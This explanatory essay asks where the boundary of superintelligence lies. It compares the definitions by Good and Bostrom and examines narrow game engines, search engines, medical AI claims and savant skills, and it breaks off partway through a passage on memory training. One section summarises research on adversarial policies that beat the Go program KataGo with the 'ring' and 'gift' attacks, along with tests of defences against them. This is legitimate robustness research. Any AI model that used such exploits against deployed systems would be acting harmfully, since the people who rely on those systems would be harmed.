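# Why narrow search engines, savants and human institutions are not superintelligence, and where the boundary lies

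## What does "superintelligence" mean?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human thinkers in practically every field. Most people who use the word today are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI), though the standard definitions allow other kinds, such as brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Much of the argument about the future of AI concerns what happens once a superintelligence exists, so it matters what counts as one.

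Some people, machines and institutions already outperform ordinary people at particular intellectual tasks. Chess programs beat world champions. A few people with savant skills (extraordinary ability in one area, with ordinary or impaired ability in most others) can name the weekday of almost any date in seconds. A large company can design airliners that no single engineer could, and the scientific community has worked out more about the world than any one scientist could learn in a lifetime. None of these is a superintelligence under the usual definitions, though some writers think those definitions are wrong about at least one of them. The disagreement depends to a surprising degree on a few words in very short passages by two authors.

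### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

The oldest of these passages comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good used this definition to argue that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

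That argument needs only a small part of the definition, that the machine be better than people at designing machines. A system that designed better AI than any human engineer would start the same chain (if the chain works at all), even if it could not write a decent letter of condolence. Perhaps Good asked for superiority in everything because he expected a machine that was better at design to be better at the rest too. He thought designers would succeed by understanding the human brain, and he guessed that people would probably build the machine in their own image. A machine modeled on a brain would presumably be a generalist.

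The current sense of "superintelligence" owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he names are social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. A system that is brilliant at proving theorems but lacks social skills therefore does not qualify. The definition does not depend on what the intellect is made of, so a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured cortical tissue could qualify, and it does not require consciousness.

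Bostrom then wrote that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, in a passage that led to much of the later dispute. They can perform tasks that no individual can, he argued, but "they are not intellects", and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom added the passage after an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom (1997), which gives the definition in almost the same words and then goes directly to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about how fast computer chips improve. So the exclusion looks like an answer to a question that the first wording had left open. It also fits a little awkwardly with the list of acceptable materials, because it seems that an ensemble of networked computers may count as one intellect but an ensemble of networked people may not. Bostrom's two sentences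 on the matter do not explain the difference.

Bostrom (2014) gives two new definitions in *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the idea to a wide public. Near the start, a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" and does so "in virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of online study notes on the book, places this definition on page 22 and says its vagueness will be cleared up later. In the chapter on the forms of superintelligence, an intellect has to "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", as quoted by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks in a skeptical public lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). Wilks adds that Bostrom concedes this is vague.

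| Definition | Kind of thing | In how many fields | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | a machine | all intellectual activities | far surpasses | any person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | an intellect, in any material | practically every field | much smarter | the best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014, early in the book | an intellect | virtually all domains of interest | greatly exceeds | humans |
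| Bostrom, 2014, chapter on forms | an intellect | many very general cognitive domains | greatly outperforms | the best current human minds |

### Four conditions

Each row of the table has the same four parts, and a candidate must satisfy all of them. It must be an intellect (or, for Good, a machine that does an intellect's work). It must have breadth (the share of fields in which it exceeds people) and a large margin (the amount by which it exceeds them within a field). The fourth part is the comparison group, the people against whom breadth and margin are measured.

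The comparison group causes the most trouble, because it changes from one wording to the next without comment. The 1998 definition uses the best human brains. Page 22 of the 2014 book uses "humans", which could mean average adults, every individual human, or conceivably all of us working together. The choice matters for a machine that performs in every field about as well as the person ranked thousandth in the world. Such a machine would play chess like a strong professional, and do surgery, tax law and organic chemistry at a level that few people reach in even one of them. It is a superintelligence if "humans" means average adults, but it fails the 1998 definition because the best human brains outperform it in every field. The later chapter's "best current human minds" returns to the stricter standard, which is also the one that fits Good's "however clever".

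Read field by field, the strict standard of "the best human brains" requires a machine to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best diplomat at diplomacy. Nobody is the best at everything, so this is much harder than beating any one person who has ever lived. Good's wording has the same effect, since it requires the machine to surpass anyone at everything. But within each field, the machine still has to beat only one individual. None of the four wordings mentions a team of experts or humanity as a whole, either of which would be a much higher bar.

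All four describe the margin as large, in different words. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a finer scale in *Superintelligent*, grading a machine's performance within a single class of problems. The lowest grade is subhuman, and the next is roughly equal to people. A weakly superhuman machine beats most people all the time and everyone most of the time. A strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin. The top grade is "optimal", where doing better is impossible.

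That top grade covers games like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. No intellect can beat a careful child at it, and it would be silly to deny that an intellect is superintelligent for that reason. Checkers has a much higher ceiling, but it still has one. Jonathan Schaeffer and his team produced a program that always makes the best possible move, and two such players draw. Yudkowsky therefore requires that, in every cognitive domain, a superintelligence be either strongly superhuman or optimal. This seems like the right fix, because it makes sense to demand a large margin only where one is possible.

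The requirement that a superintelligence be an intellect is the least explained of the four. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he leaves the nature of intelligence unclear. In the book's first chapter, he does describe general intelligence in terms of common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. This description helps in deciding whether a computer program is intelligent, but is much less helpful for deciding whether ten thousand employees amount to one intellect or ten thousand.

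### Domains, narrow systems and AGI

A domain is a family of tasks that draw on the same knowledge and skills, such as chess or medical diagnosis. There is no official list of domains, so a system's breadth depends on how someone divides tasks into them. A program that plays chess, checkers and Go has mastered three domains if each game counts separately, but only one if they are grouped as "board games". Bostrom's phrase "of interest" also requires a judgment about which domains are interesting.

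A narrow system performs well in one domain and is useless outside it. The classic example is a chess program. A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor proved enough to play like a grandmaster, and Bostrom says of such an AI, "It plays chess; it can do no other." People had once supposed, not unreasonably in his view, that playing at that level would require a high degree of general intelligence, including the ability to learn abstract concepts, plan flexibly and perhaps even model the opponent's thinking. In 2014 he judged essentially all AI systems then in use to be narrow. Today's systems are not all narrow, since a single chatbot can draft letters, write software and do mathematics.

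Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports used a similar concept, "human-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a much lower standard than matching the best human brains. Some of the AI researchers whose interviews he cites found the idea of a "human level" ill-defined or misleading. Computers, for example, surpassed people at arithmetic decades before they could hold a conversation. Any machine that reaches the human level in its weakest domain will be far above it in many others, so there may never be a time when an AI is just as smart as a person overall.

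Still, the terms fit together. AGI has a breadth that narrow systems lack, and superintelligence adds a margin over the strongest human rivals.

### Three ways to be better

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) gives the standard example of a simulated human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological one and could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

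A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that far outperforms any existing mind or institution across many general domains. It works best on tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves by adding minds or organizing them better.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. The usual analogy is the gap between humans and other animals.

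*Superintelligence 5*, study notes on this chapter of the book, compares this to baking. A baker can improve by baking faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The analogy fits collectives only loosely, as the notes more or less acknowledge, because hiring more bakers is a way to get more or better cakes and hardly a separate kind of improvement.

Speed superintelligence is defined as doing everything a human mind does, but faster. Wilks objects that speed cannot be sufficient, since very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. He is right about calculators, but they do only one of the things a human mind does, so the definition's breadth condition already excludes them.

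The comparison group also changes again. *Speed superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo that follows Bostrom's book, describes a system that can do what a *typical* human mind can do, only much faster. A typical mind might not outdo the best human brains at mathematics, even with ten thousand times as long to think. A collective superintelligence has to far outperform every cognitive system that exists at present, so no present-day institution can qualify, because it would have to far outperform itself.

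### Which condition does each case fail?

A chess program outplays even the world champion by a more than sufficient margin, but it isn't superintelligent because it lacks breadth. Wilks says the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

People with savant skills also lack the breadth that superintelligence requires. They clearly have intellects, and they can vastly outperform ordinary people, but only in one or two domains.

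Geniuses fail on margin. Some of them range widely, so breadth is not always the obstacle, but a genius belongs to the comparison group. The best human brain cannot be much smarter than the best human brains. (Against average adults, a sufficiently gifted polymath might come uncomfortably close to satisfying the page-22 wording, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter one.)

Institutions are the hard case because a company or the scientific community can do many things that no individual can, often by a huge margin, and its abilities are far broader than a chess program's. Bostrom still faulted institutions on breadth, noting that nobody can have a conversation with one. His more basic objection was that an institution may not be an intellect at all, in which case how much it can do is irrelevant.

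## Why does a chess program or a web search engine not count?

A chess program lacks breadth because of how it chooses moves. The basic method is simple enough to carry out by hand on a small example.

### How a program picks a move

Suppose it is White's turn. The program lists White's legal moves, then Black's replies to each, then White's answers to those replies, and so on, building a tree of possible games. Following every branch to the end would take far too long, so the program stops at some depth and scores the last position on each branch, high if White stands well and low if Black does. It then works backward, giving each earlier position the lowest score among the positions that can follow it if Black is to move, and the highest if White is. The score that reaches the current position is the best result White can force, as far as the program has looked. This procedure is called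 minimax, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces its use with a scoring function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

Searching every possible line of play is hard because the number of positions grows so quickly. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical middlegame position. Looking two half-moves ahead (one by each side) gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 final positions. Looking eight half-moves ahead gives 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, which would take 26 days for a computer that scores a million positions a second. At a tournament pace of about three minutes a move, the same computer would get only five or six half-moves deep, according to *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game search. Grandmaster play requires looking much further.

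Most of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees White a score of 3. It then examines move B and finds that Black's first reply leads to a score of 2. It can drop B without checking Black's other replies, because Black can already hold White to 2. Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the tree and always arrives at the same score as full minimax.

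The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. In the ideal case, it always examines the strongest move first. It then has to check every reply to White's best move, but needs only one good reply to rule out each of the others. The number of positions therefore multiplies by 35 only at every second level of the tree. For a tree with *w* moves per position and an even depth *d*, the program must examine at least 2*w*^(d/2) − 1 final positions. With 35 moves and a depth of eight, that is 2 × 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249 positions instead of 2.3 trillion, and the search takes three seconds instead of 26 days.

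Strong programs come close to this ideal. They search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and use the best moves from each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next. Plaat reports that the first move they examine is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

The scoring function contains most of a program's chess knowledge. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe it, the leading program Stockfish then added up features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and the safety of the king, each with its own weight. Since 2020 Stockfish has used a small neural network for the scoring and kept the alpha-beta search. Its estimated rating in November 2026 was about 3650. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. (The two figures come from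 different pools of opponents, so the gap is only approximate, but nobody doubts that it is enormous.)

AlphaZero, built by Silver's team at DeepMind, replaced both the search and the hand-made scoring. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds the tree unevenly, one path at a time. Each path starts from the current position and favors moves that have scored well so far, that the network rates as likely, or that earlier paths have seldom tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program averages that score into every position along the way. After many paths, the program plays a move that the search has visited often. Earlier Go programs used the same kind of search without a network. They scored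 a position by playing more or less random moves to the end of the game and seeing who won, which worked surprisingly well.

AlphaZero's network began with random settings and trained on games it played against itself. After each game, training brought the network's estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The search was better than the network alone, so the network gradually learned to produce in one step what had previously taken a search, and the improved network made the next search better.

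DeepMind gave AlphaZero no chess knowledge except the rules. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialized chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million.

AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. The instance that plays chess can't play Go, so each one is still narrow, even though the training method is general.

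### What the method needs

All of these programs depend on fixed rules that determine the legal moves in any position, an exact simulator that shows the position each move would produce, and a clear score at the end. For AlphaZero, all this also had to take little enough computation to allow tens of millions of practice games.

Law has rules, but lawyers spend much of their time arguing about what the rules mean, and a judge can change the interpretation halfway through a case. No one can simulate what a particular jury would have done after a different closing speech. Winning is an imperfect score, because a good lawyer sometimes advises a client to settle a case they could win.

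Friendship is even less like chess. Someone talking to a friend whose father has just died has no list of legal moves to choose from and can't take back a clumsy remark to try another. Friendship also has no score, and keeping one would probably make someone a worse friend.

In science, the researcher is trying to discover the rules. An exact simulator of a poorly understood disease would have to contain the knowledge the research is supposed to produce. Experiments provide a kind of score, but slowly, and they don't show which questions were worth asking. Biologists took more than thirty years to recognize the importance of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity.

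Most of what people think about does not meet the requirements. Formal mathematics is the best example of a field that does, because a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind has adapted AlphaZero's method to it.

AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, shows how far a narrow system can go in science when someone has already put the problem in a suitable form. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence. The second version, from 2020, compares the sequence with related ones from other species. Positions that tend to mutate together are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network uses such clues to predict the three-dimensional structure and estimate how reliable each part of the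 prediction is.

This problem has a clear score, since researchers can compare a prediction with a measured structure. It also had plenty of examples, because biologists had spent decades building a public database of well over 100,000 measured structures. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical prediction was about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold project, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

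No human can work out a protein's structure from its sequence just by thinking, so AlphaFold far outperforms people at this task. But it can't decide which protein is worth studying, design an experiment to find out what the protein does in a living cell, or notice that a colleague's result makes the project pointless. Biologists still do these things, using AlphaFold as a very good instrument.

### Breadth that belongs to other people

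A web search engine's breadth comes from the people who wrote the pages it searches. It seems much broader than AlphaFold because it can return something useful about Byzantine taxation, knee pain or the rules of cricket.

A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. The search engine then builds an index like the one at the back of a book, which lists the pages that contain each word. For the query "fish oil", it takes the lists for "fish" and "oil" and keeps the pages on both. There can be millions of these, so the engine has to rank them. Google's original method, PageRank, counted links as votes and gave more weight to votes from pages that had many votes themselves. A page's score is the share of time someone would spend on it if they clicked links at random and occasionally jumped to a random page. Modern engines add many other signals, including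 estimates of how closely a page matches the meaning of a query.

None of these steps requires working out anything that the pages leave unsaid. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found a good example of what this misses. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers turn cold and white, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had put the two findings together and suggested fish oil as a treatment, so Swanson did, and a small trial later found some benefit. A search engine of the classic kind could have found both sets of papers for anyone who asked. It could not have found the suggestion, because there was no page to find. (Many search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links, but that comes from a general-purpose language model.)

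The technology writer Kevin Kelly also uses this case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog, The Technium. He observes that nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, even though its memory is far beyond ours, because people can do many things better than it can.

### Losing at Go to a weak player

Game programs are too narrow to count as superintelligence, but they seem to outperform humans by a wide margin. In Go, that margin turned out to be less secure than people had thought.

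Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses AlphaZero-style training and plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

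It found a strange strategy of getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for it to play well beyond human strength. The attack still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

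The adversary is otherwise terrible at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned its trick by studying its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and its win rate recovered to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own retraining, which had continued. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining the victim to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision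 transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was the cause. *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the research group FAR.AI's website, adds a result for the first defense with deeper search.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, retrained, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, retrained, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
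| KataGo, retrained, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, retrained, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, retrained, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | ring, by the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | ring, by a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine-round arms race | ring, by a new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

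In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defenses made attacks harder to carry out, and deeper search often reduced their win rate. Training against a known attack worked well, but every defended program still lost to some newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that look only slightly different to a human. An amateur who understands why the ring is in danger can deal with all of them, but the programs seem to have learned something more like a collection of particular rings than that general principle.

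On Yudkowsky's scale, a strongly superhuman player beats everyone by a significant margin. KataGo did so against people who played normal Go, but not against a person who knew about the ring. No human champion has to face an opponent who has practiced thousands of times against a frozen copy of their brain, and people might have equally embarrassing blind spots if they did. But a person who lost to the ring would probably work out what had happened after a game or two, while the networks in these tests did not change between games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other games may be different, and these results don't suggest that an amateur could beat Stockfish this way.

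### Could enough narrow systems add up to a superintelligence?

If most narrow systems lack only breadth, the obvious remedy is to collect many of them. A bundle with a superhuman program for every domain, including chess, protein structures and tax law, would seem to satisfy the definition.

Kelly's essay makes part of this objection, though he uses it to argue that superintelligence is a myth. He thinks intelligence has many separate dimensions and that no mind can be the best at all of them, because every design involves trade-offs. He compares AI with industrial machines, which as a class can outdo every physical achievement of a person, although no single machine can. The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic about combining narrow systems, and argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI may develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, that together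 could do anything people would want from a single superintelligent agent.

The usual definitions of superintelligence don't need an agreed scale for ranking a squirrel against a search engine, which Kelly is right to say doesn't exist. A system that beats people in practically every field comes out ahead however anyone weights the fields. Kelly's argument about trade-offs also uses the wrong comparison group. A general system may never play chess as well as Stockfish, but a superintelligence only has to beat human players, who are much weaker.

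A more practical problem with the bundle is that someone has to run it. A 61-year-old dairy farmer who has just had a worrying medical scan might wonder whether to sell his herd. One program estimates his chances of survival, another forecasts milk prices and a third works out the tax on a sale. Each might do this better than any human expert, but somebody still has to notice that the survival estimate affects the tax calculation, and that neither matters much if his daughter wants to take over the farm.

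If a person frames the questions and combines the answers, the whole system is limited by how well that person can do both. If a program does it, that program has to understand enough about medicine, tax, farming and families to see how they affect one another, so it is no longer narrow. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) consider a future in which people take advice from several narrow but superhuman AI advisers and then weigh it themselves, perhaps with help from an adviser on morality. But a moral adviser that can weigh a cancer prognosis against a daughter's hopes seems to be a generalist.

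Adding more programs doesn't solve this, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of programs. A bundle that covers 1,000 domains has 499,500 pairs of domains and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody could build a specialist for each. Drexler answers that one of the services would develop new services, so the bundle could fill its own gaps. If that worked quickly for any task that came up, I think the objection would succeed, because the bundle would have all the breadth the definition requires. Bostrom's 1998 definition also allows an ensemble of networked computers. But the bundle's breadth would come from the part that recognizes what is missing and builds it, and that part would be general.

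### "Medical superintelligence"

Some writers apply the word "superintelligence" to narrow systems. Erler and Müller attribute to Bostrom the idea of a "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly surpasses people in one area. Their examples are AlphaZero and Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" is fine as long as the adjective stays attached. The adjective removes the breadth condition and keeps the others. A pocket calculator might then be a domain-specific superintelligence in arithmetic, without being any cause for concern. Confusion starts when someone drops the adjective and applies conclusions about general superintelligence, such as Good's intelligence explosion, to a narrow system. Deep Blue, for example, could not have designed its successor. Researchers who write about superintelligence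 without an adjective still tend to require breadth. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as exceeding what human collectives can do across a very broad spectrum of tasks.

Microsoft popularized the phrase "medical superintelligence" in June 2025, when King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced a system that diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The journal publishes some of the hardest diagnostic puzzles in medicine. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a realistic price. A language model with access to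 the case file supplies the answers, and another grades the final diagnosis.

Twenty-one British and American physicians got 20% of their cases right, at an average cost of $2,963 per case. Microsoft's system, which uses a language model to simulate a panel of five doctors, got 80% right at $2,397 per case. Its most accurate setting got 85.5% right at $7,184 per case.

This is an impressive result, but the comparison group was weak. The physicians were generalists, though such cases often need several specialists, and they worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. King and Nori say this was to make a fair comparison with raw human performance. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, reply that such resources define modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The test shows that the system beats a typical generalist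 working from memory, but it doesn't compare the system with the best specialist for each case, as the strict definition of superintelligence would require, or with a hospital team.

The exercise also covers only part of medicine. King and Nori acknowledge that the system needs testing on everyday complaints. A set of famous puzzles can't show how often the system would suspect a rare tropical disease in someone with a cold. Doctors have to earn a frightened patient's trust, which the exercise did not measure.

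Most of this "medical" superintelligence's ability was not specifically medical. One language model, OpenAI's o3, played all five imaginary doctors, and it scored 78.6% on the same cases without the panel (though at $7,850 a case). Unlike Deep Blue, o3 was a general-purpose model, which Microsoft tested on medicine but which could also have drafted a lease.

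## Why do savants and geniuses not count?

A chess computer is narrow because its designers only wanted it to play chess. Nobody designed people with savant skills, so their narrowness is harder to explain. They have a human brain, which in most people learns many different skills, yet one of their abilities has developed far beyond the rest.

### Savant syndrome

The psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2009), in *The savant syndrome*, describes people with serious mental disabilities who also have an "island of genius". Most savants excel in a surprisingly narrow range of areas: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial tasks such as judging distances without instruments. Most of what people do for a living falls outside these areas. A savant's skill always comes with a remarkable memory, but that memory seldom extends much beyond the skill.

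The most common savant skills are fairly modest, such as memorizing license plates or the sounds of vacuum cleaner motors. Prodigious savants, whose abilities would be spectacular in anyone, are extremely rare. Treffert thought fewer than 100 were alive.

Estimates of how many autistic people have savant skills vary widely. The usual figure of one in ten comes from a 1978 survey of 5,400 autistic children, in which parents reported special abilities in 531. Park (2023), in *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Savant Syndrome*, reviewed 40 studies and found rates from 10% to 50%. The rate depends heavily on who is judging. Chang, Mahardani and Wati (2026), in *Savant Abilities in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, describe a study of 76 autistic people in which 53% of parents and 21% of teachers reported an exceptional skill, while 29% of psychologists' assessments found one. Parents and teachers agreed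 about who had such a skill only slightly more often than expected by chance. Among people with intellectual disabilities in general, the rate is closer to one in a thousand.

Kim Peek, the inspiration for the film *Rain Man*, was the best-known prodigious savant. He lacked a corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. He read the left page of a book with his left eye and the right page with his right eye, and according to Treffert he memorized more than 6,000 books. He knew the maps at the front of telephone directories well enough to give directions between any two American cities, and then street by street within the destination.

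Peek is a harder case than most savants because his knowledge covered about fourteen subjects, including history, literature and sports. He relied on recall in all of them. His recall was extraordinary, but a superintelligence would also have to apply what it knew. Peek had trouble explaining common proverbs, and when his father once asked him to lower his voice in a restaurant, he took the request literally and slid down in his chair. He also depended on his father for everyday care, including buttoning his shirt.

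In Treffert's experience, savants usually keep their skills as their language and social abilities improve, which seems to count against Kevin Kelly's claim that every mind has weaknesses that come with its strengths. The famous case of Nadia, an autistic girl who drew brilliantly as a small child and lost the gift when she went to school, seems to support Kelly, but Treffert regards her as an exception. He finds that the most gifted savants often progress from copying to improvising and then to creating new work. He had once written that savants were not very creative, and later said he had been wrong.

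Chang and colleagues combined the results of 13 studies and found that autistic savants scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests than other autistic people, equivalent to about 11 points on an IQ scale. The two groups did not differ significantly in social functioning. This is some evidence against a trade-off, but it is not very strong, because parents are more likely to notice a special skill in a child who is able in other ways, and some of the cognitive tests measured memory, which savant skills depend on.

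### How to find the weekday of any date

Calendar calculation requires only easy arithmetic, though it looks like magic. For example, someone can work out the weekday of the first Moon landing, 20 July 1969, from a date in 2025. An ordinary year has 365 days, or 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, and two when a leap day comes in between. Over 28 years with seven leap days, it moves forward 28 + 7 = 35 days, or exactly five weeks. The calendar therefore repeats every 28 years (except across a year like 1900, which had no leap day), so 1969 has the same calendar as 1997 and 2025. Someone who remembers that 1 July 2025 was a Tuesday knows that the 22nd was also a Tuesday. The 20th was therefore a Sunday, as was the day of the Moon landing.

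For distant centuries, a longer cycle applies, in which weekdays repeat every 400 years. Each year shifts a date by one weekday, and each leap day shifts it by one more. Any 400 years contain 97 leap days, so the total shift is 400 + 97 = 497 days, or exactly 71 weeks.

Many savants who can name the weekday of a date have never learned a formula. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* describes children who absorb the rules from a few calendars and can then use them in both directions, listing the years in which March begins on a Friday as fast as they name the weekday of a date. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, a case study of a young autistic man, FC, reports that he thinks of the weekdays as musical notes, with C for Monday and B for Sunday. He named the correct weekday for nine out of ten past dates and nine out of ten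 future ones.

Memory seems to help as well. Park summarizes an experiment in which three autistic calendar savants were faster and more accurate on past dates than three other people with the skill, but had no advantage on future dates. This is what one would expect if the savants remembered actual calendars.

People without any disability can also learn calendar calculation. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* mentions the distinguished mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway. Conway practiced by having his computer quiz him on random dates whenever he logged in.

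*Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) tested how quickly beginners could learn calendar calculation. The researchers taught the rules for a single year, 2015, to 13 autistic savants who could not already do calendar calculation, 10 other autistic people, and 35 people with neither autism nor a savant skill. After about 35 minutes of training, the non-autistic group got roughly three-quarters of the dates right. They took more than ten seconds per answer on average, too slow to match an expert, but they had learned more than most people would expect in that time.

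### Where the skills come from

One theory is that savants focus on details rather than wholes. Psychologists call this weak central coherence and test for it by asking people to find a small shape hidden in a larger picture or to copy a pattern with colored blocks. Autistic people often do well on these tests, according to studies summarized in *Weak central coherence in neurodevelopmental disorders*, but *The Broader Autism Phenotype and Its Implications on the Etiology and Treatment* notes that other researchers found no difference. The theory explains less well why some autistic people become savants and most do not. In a survey of thinking styles by Hughes and colleagues, autistic savants reported no more focus on detail than other autistic adults. In another study, nine savant artists were better than other autistic people at copying block patterns, but no better at finding hidden shapes.

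Under a similar theory, enhanced perceptual functioning, autistic people see and hear more sharply rather than having difficulty with wholes. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, studied 254 autistic people and found unusually strong perception in 58% of them, against 13% of a comparison group. However, people with a special skill did not tend to have their sharpest perception in the sense that the skill relies on, which is some evidence against the theory. Hughes and colleagues found that savants reported more sensory sensitivity than other autistic people. But their questionnaire asked about things like whether bright lights hurt, and a person can find bright lights painful without seeing especially well.

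A drive to find rules would explain why so many savants choose calendars, numbers and music, which are full of rules. In the survey by Hughes and colleagues, savants scored higher than other autistic people on a questionnaire about this drive. But the savants in the calendar experiment, who were mostly different people, didn't learn the rules better than everyone else, as we would expect if they had a special gift for spotting rules. They were about as accurate as the non-autistic group and much slower, taking almost 18 seconds on the harder questions while the other groups took 12.

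Hughes and colleagues think the savants were slow because they were checking their answers. That would fit the survey, in which savants scored higher than other autistic people on a scale of worries and a need to get things "just right". Someone with that temperament and an interest in calendars may practice unprompted for thousands of hours. This explanation has the best support, but the savants in these experiments identified their own skills and could all fill in long online questionnaires, so they may have had little in common with Kim Peek.

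Practice also can't fully explain the few people who acquire a savant skill after a brain injury, or the elderly dementia patients who suddenly become able to paint. Treffert suspects that damage to the left side of the brain sometimes leads the right side to compensate. *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (Snyder, 2009) suggests that everyone's brain contains the raw information savants use, but most people can't access it. Treffert concludes that no single theory explains all savants.

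### From 7 digits to 79

Practice can greatly increase how many digits a person with an ordinary memory can recall. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which a researcher read random digits aloud to a student, Steve Faloon, at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was right and one digit shorter if he was wrong. Faloon began with a span of 7 digits, which is about average. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could recall 79.

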